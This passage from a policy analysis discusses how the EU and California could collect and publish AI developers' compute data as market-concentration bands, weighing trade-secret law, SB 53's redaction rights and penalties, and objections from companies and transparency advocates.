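| Briefings | A clear power to use AI Act filings on models in competition cases | A duty to file compute, and a wider list of reports that officials may pass on |
| Named publication | A new duty on providers in the AI Act | A new item in transparency reports, without the right to redact it |

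The EU has less to change because its AI Office can already obtain the compute data. Lawmakers could give vetted researchers access to it, as the Digital Services Act does for data from very large online platforms. A duty to publish by name would not conflict with the Trade Secrets Directive, which allows laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest.

California would first need the data for a concentration measure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives some basis for such a measure, since its findings state that greater transparency can advance competition. It also directs the Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the compute threshold, to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. Outsiders could verify this far more easily if developers had to publish their compute.

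The California Legislature would also have to justify keeping a new compute filing secret, because the state constitution requires lawmakers to justify any law that limits public access to government records. In SB 53, they justified the exemption by saying that the exempt reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not cite trade secrets or competition, so they would need a separate justification for market data.

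A duty to publish by name would face two further problems in California. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, so they would often redact a new item on compute unless the law removed that right. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue, so a company might prefer paying it to publishing. Publishing old filings would also be legally risky, because the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets submitted under a promise of confidentiality. California could reduce that risk by applying the duty only to future models.

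The state would also have to coordinate its releases. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from developers' employees, separate from the Cal OES summary of incidents. If Cal OES counted no incidents and the Attorney General counted one employee report, journalists would look for the employee. A single office should check both summaries, and any concentration figure, before release.

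### Objections from companies and from advocates of transparency

AI companies can argue that a concentration figure helps their closest rival most, because the second-largest company knows its own compute and can use the figure to make a good estimate of the leader's. This is a convincing objection to publishing an exact HHI for Market B. It is much weaker if the regulator publishes a band under which the leader's share could be anywhere from 54 to 74 percent, and weaker still if the regulator also withholds the total.

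The companies can reply that a harmless band may become revealing when a rival combines it with last year's band, a press report and another government's statistics. That is a good reason to publish rarely and to test each release against what is already public. It does not justify permanent secrecy, because compute figures lose most of their value to a rival as they age.

Advocates of transparency can object that these protections are strictest when one company dominates, which is when the public most needs the information. They can also object that nobody outside the regulator can check a band calculated from secret files, though letting researchers check it in a secure room could address this. The first objection is harder to answer. A band of 4,000–6,000 shows that Market B is far more concentrated than Market A, but not who leads or by how much.

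Those who want that information have a better case for publication by named company, after a delay, than for a more precise index. The second company in Market B could use an exact HHI to work out the leader's share almost exactly, while everyone else could only narrow that share to a range of eight points and would not learn which company held it.
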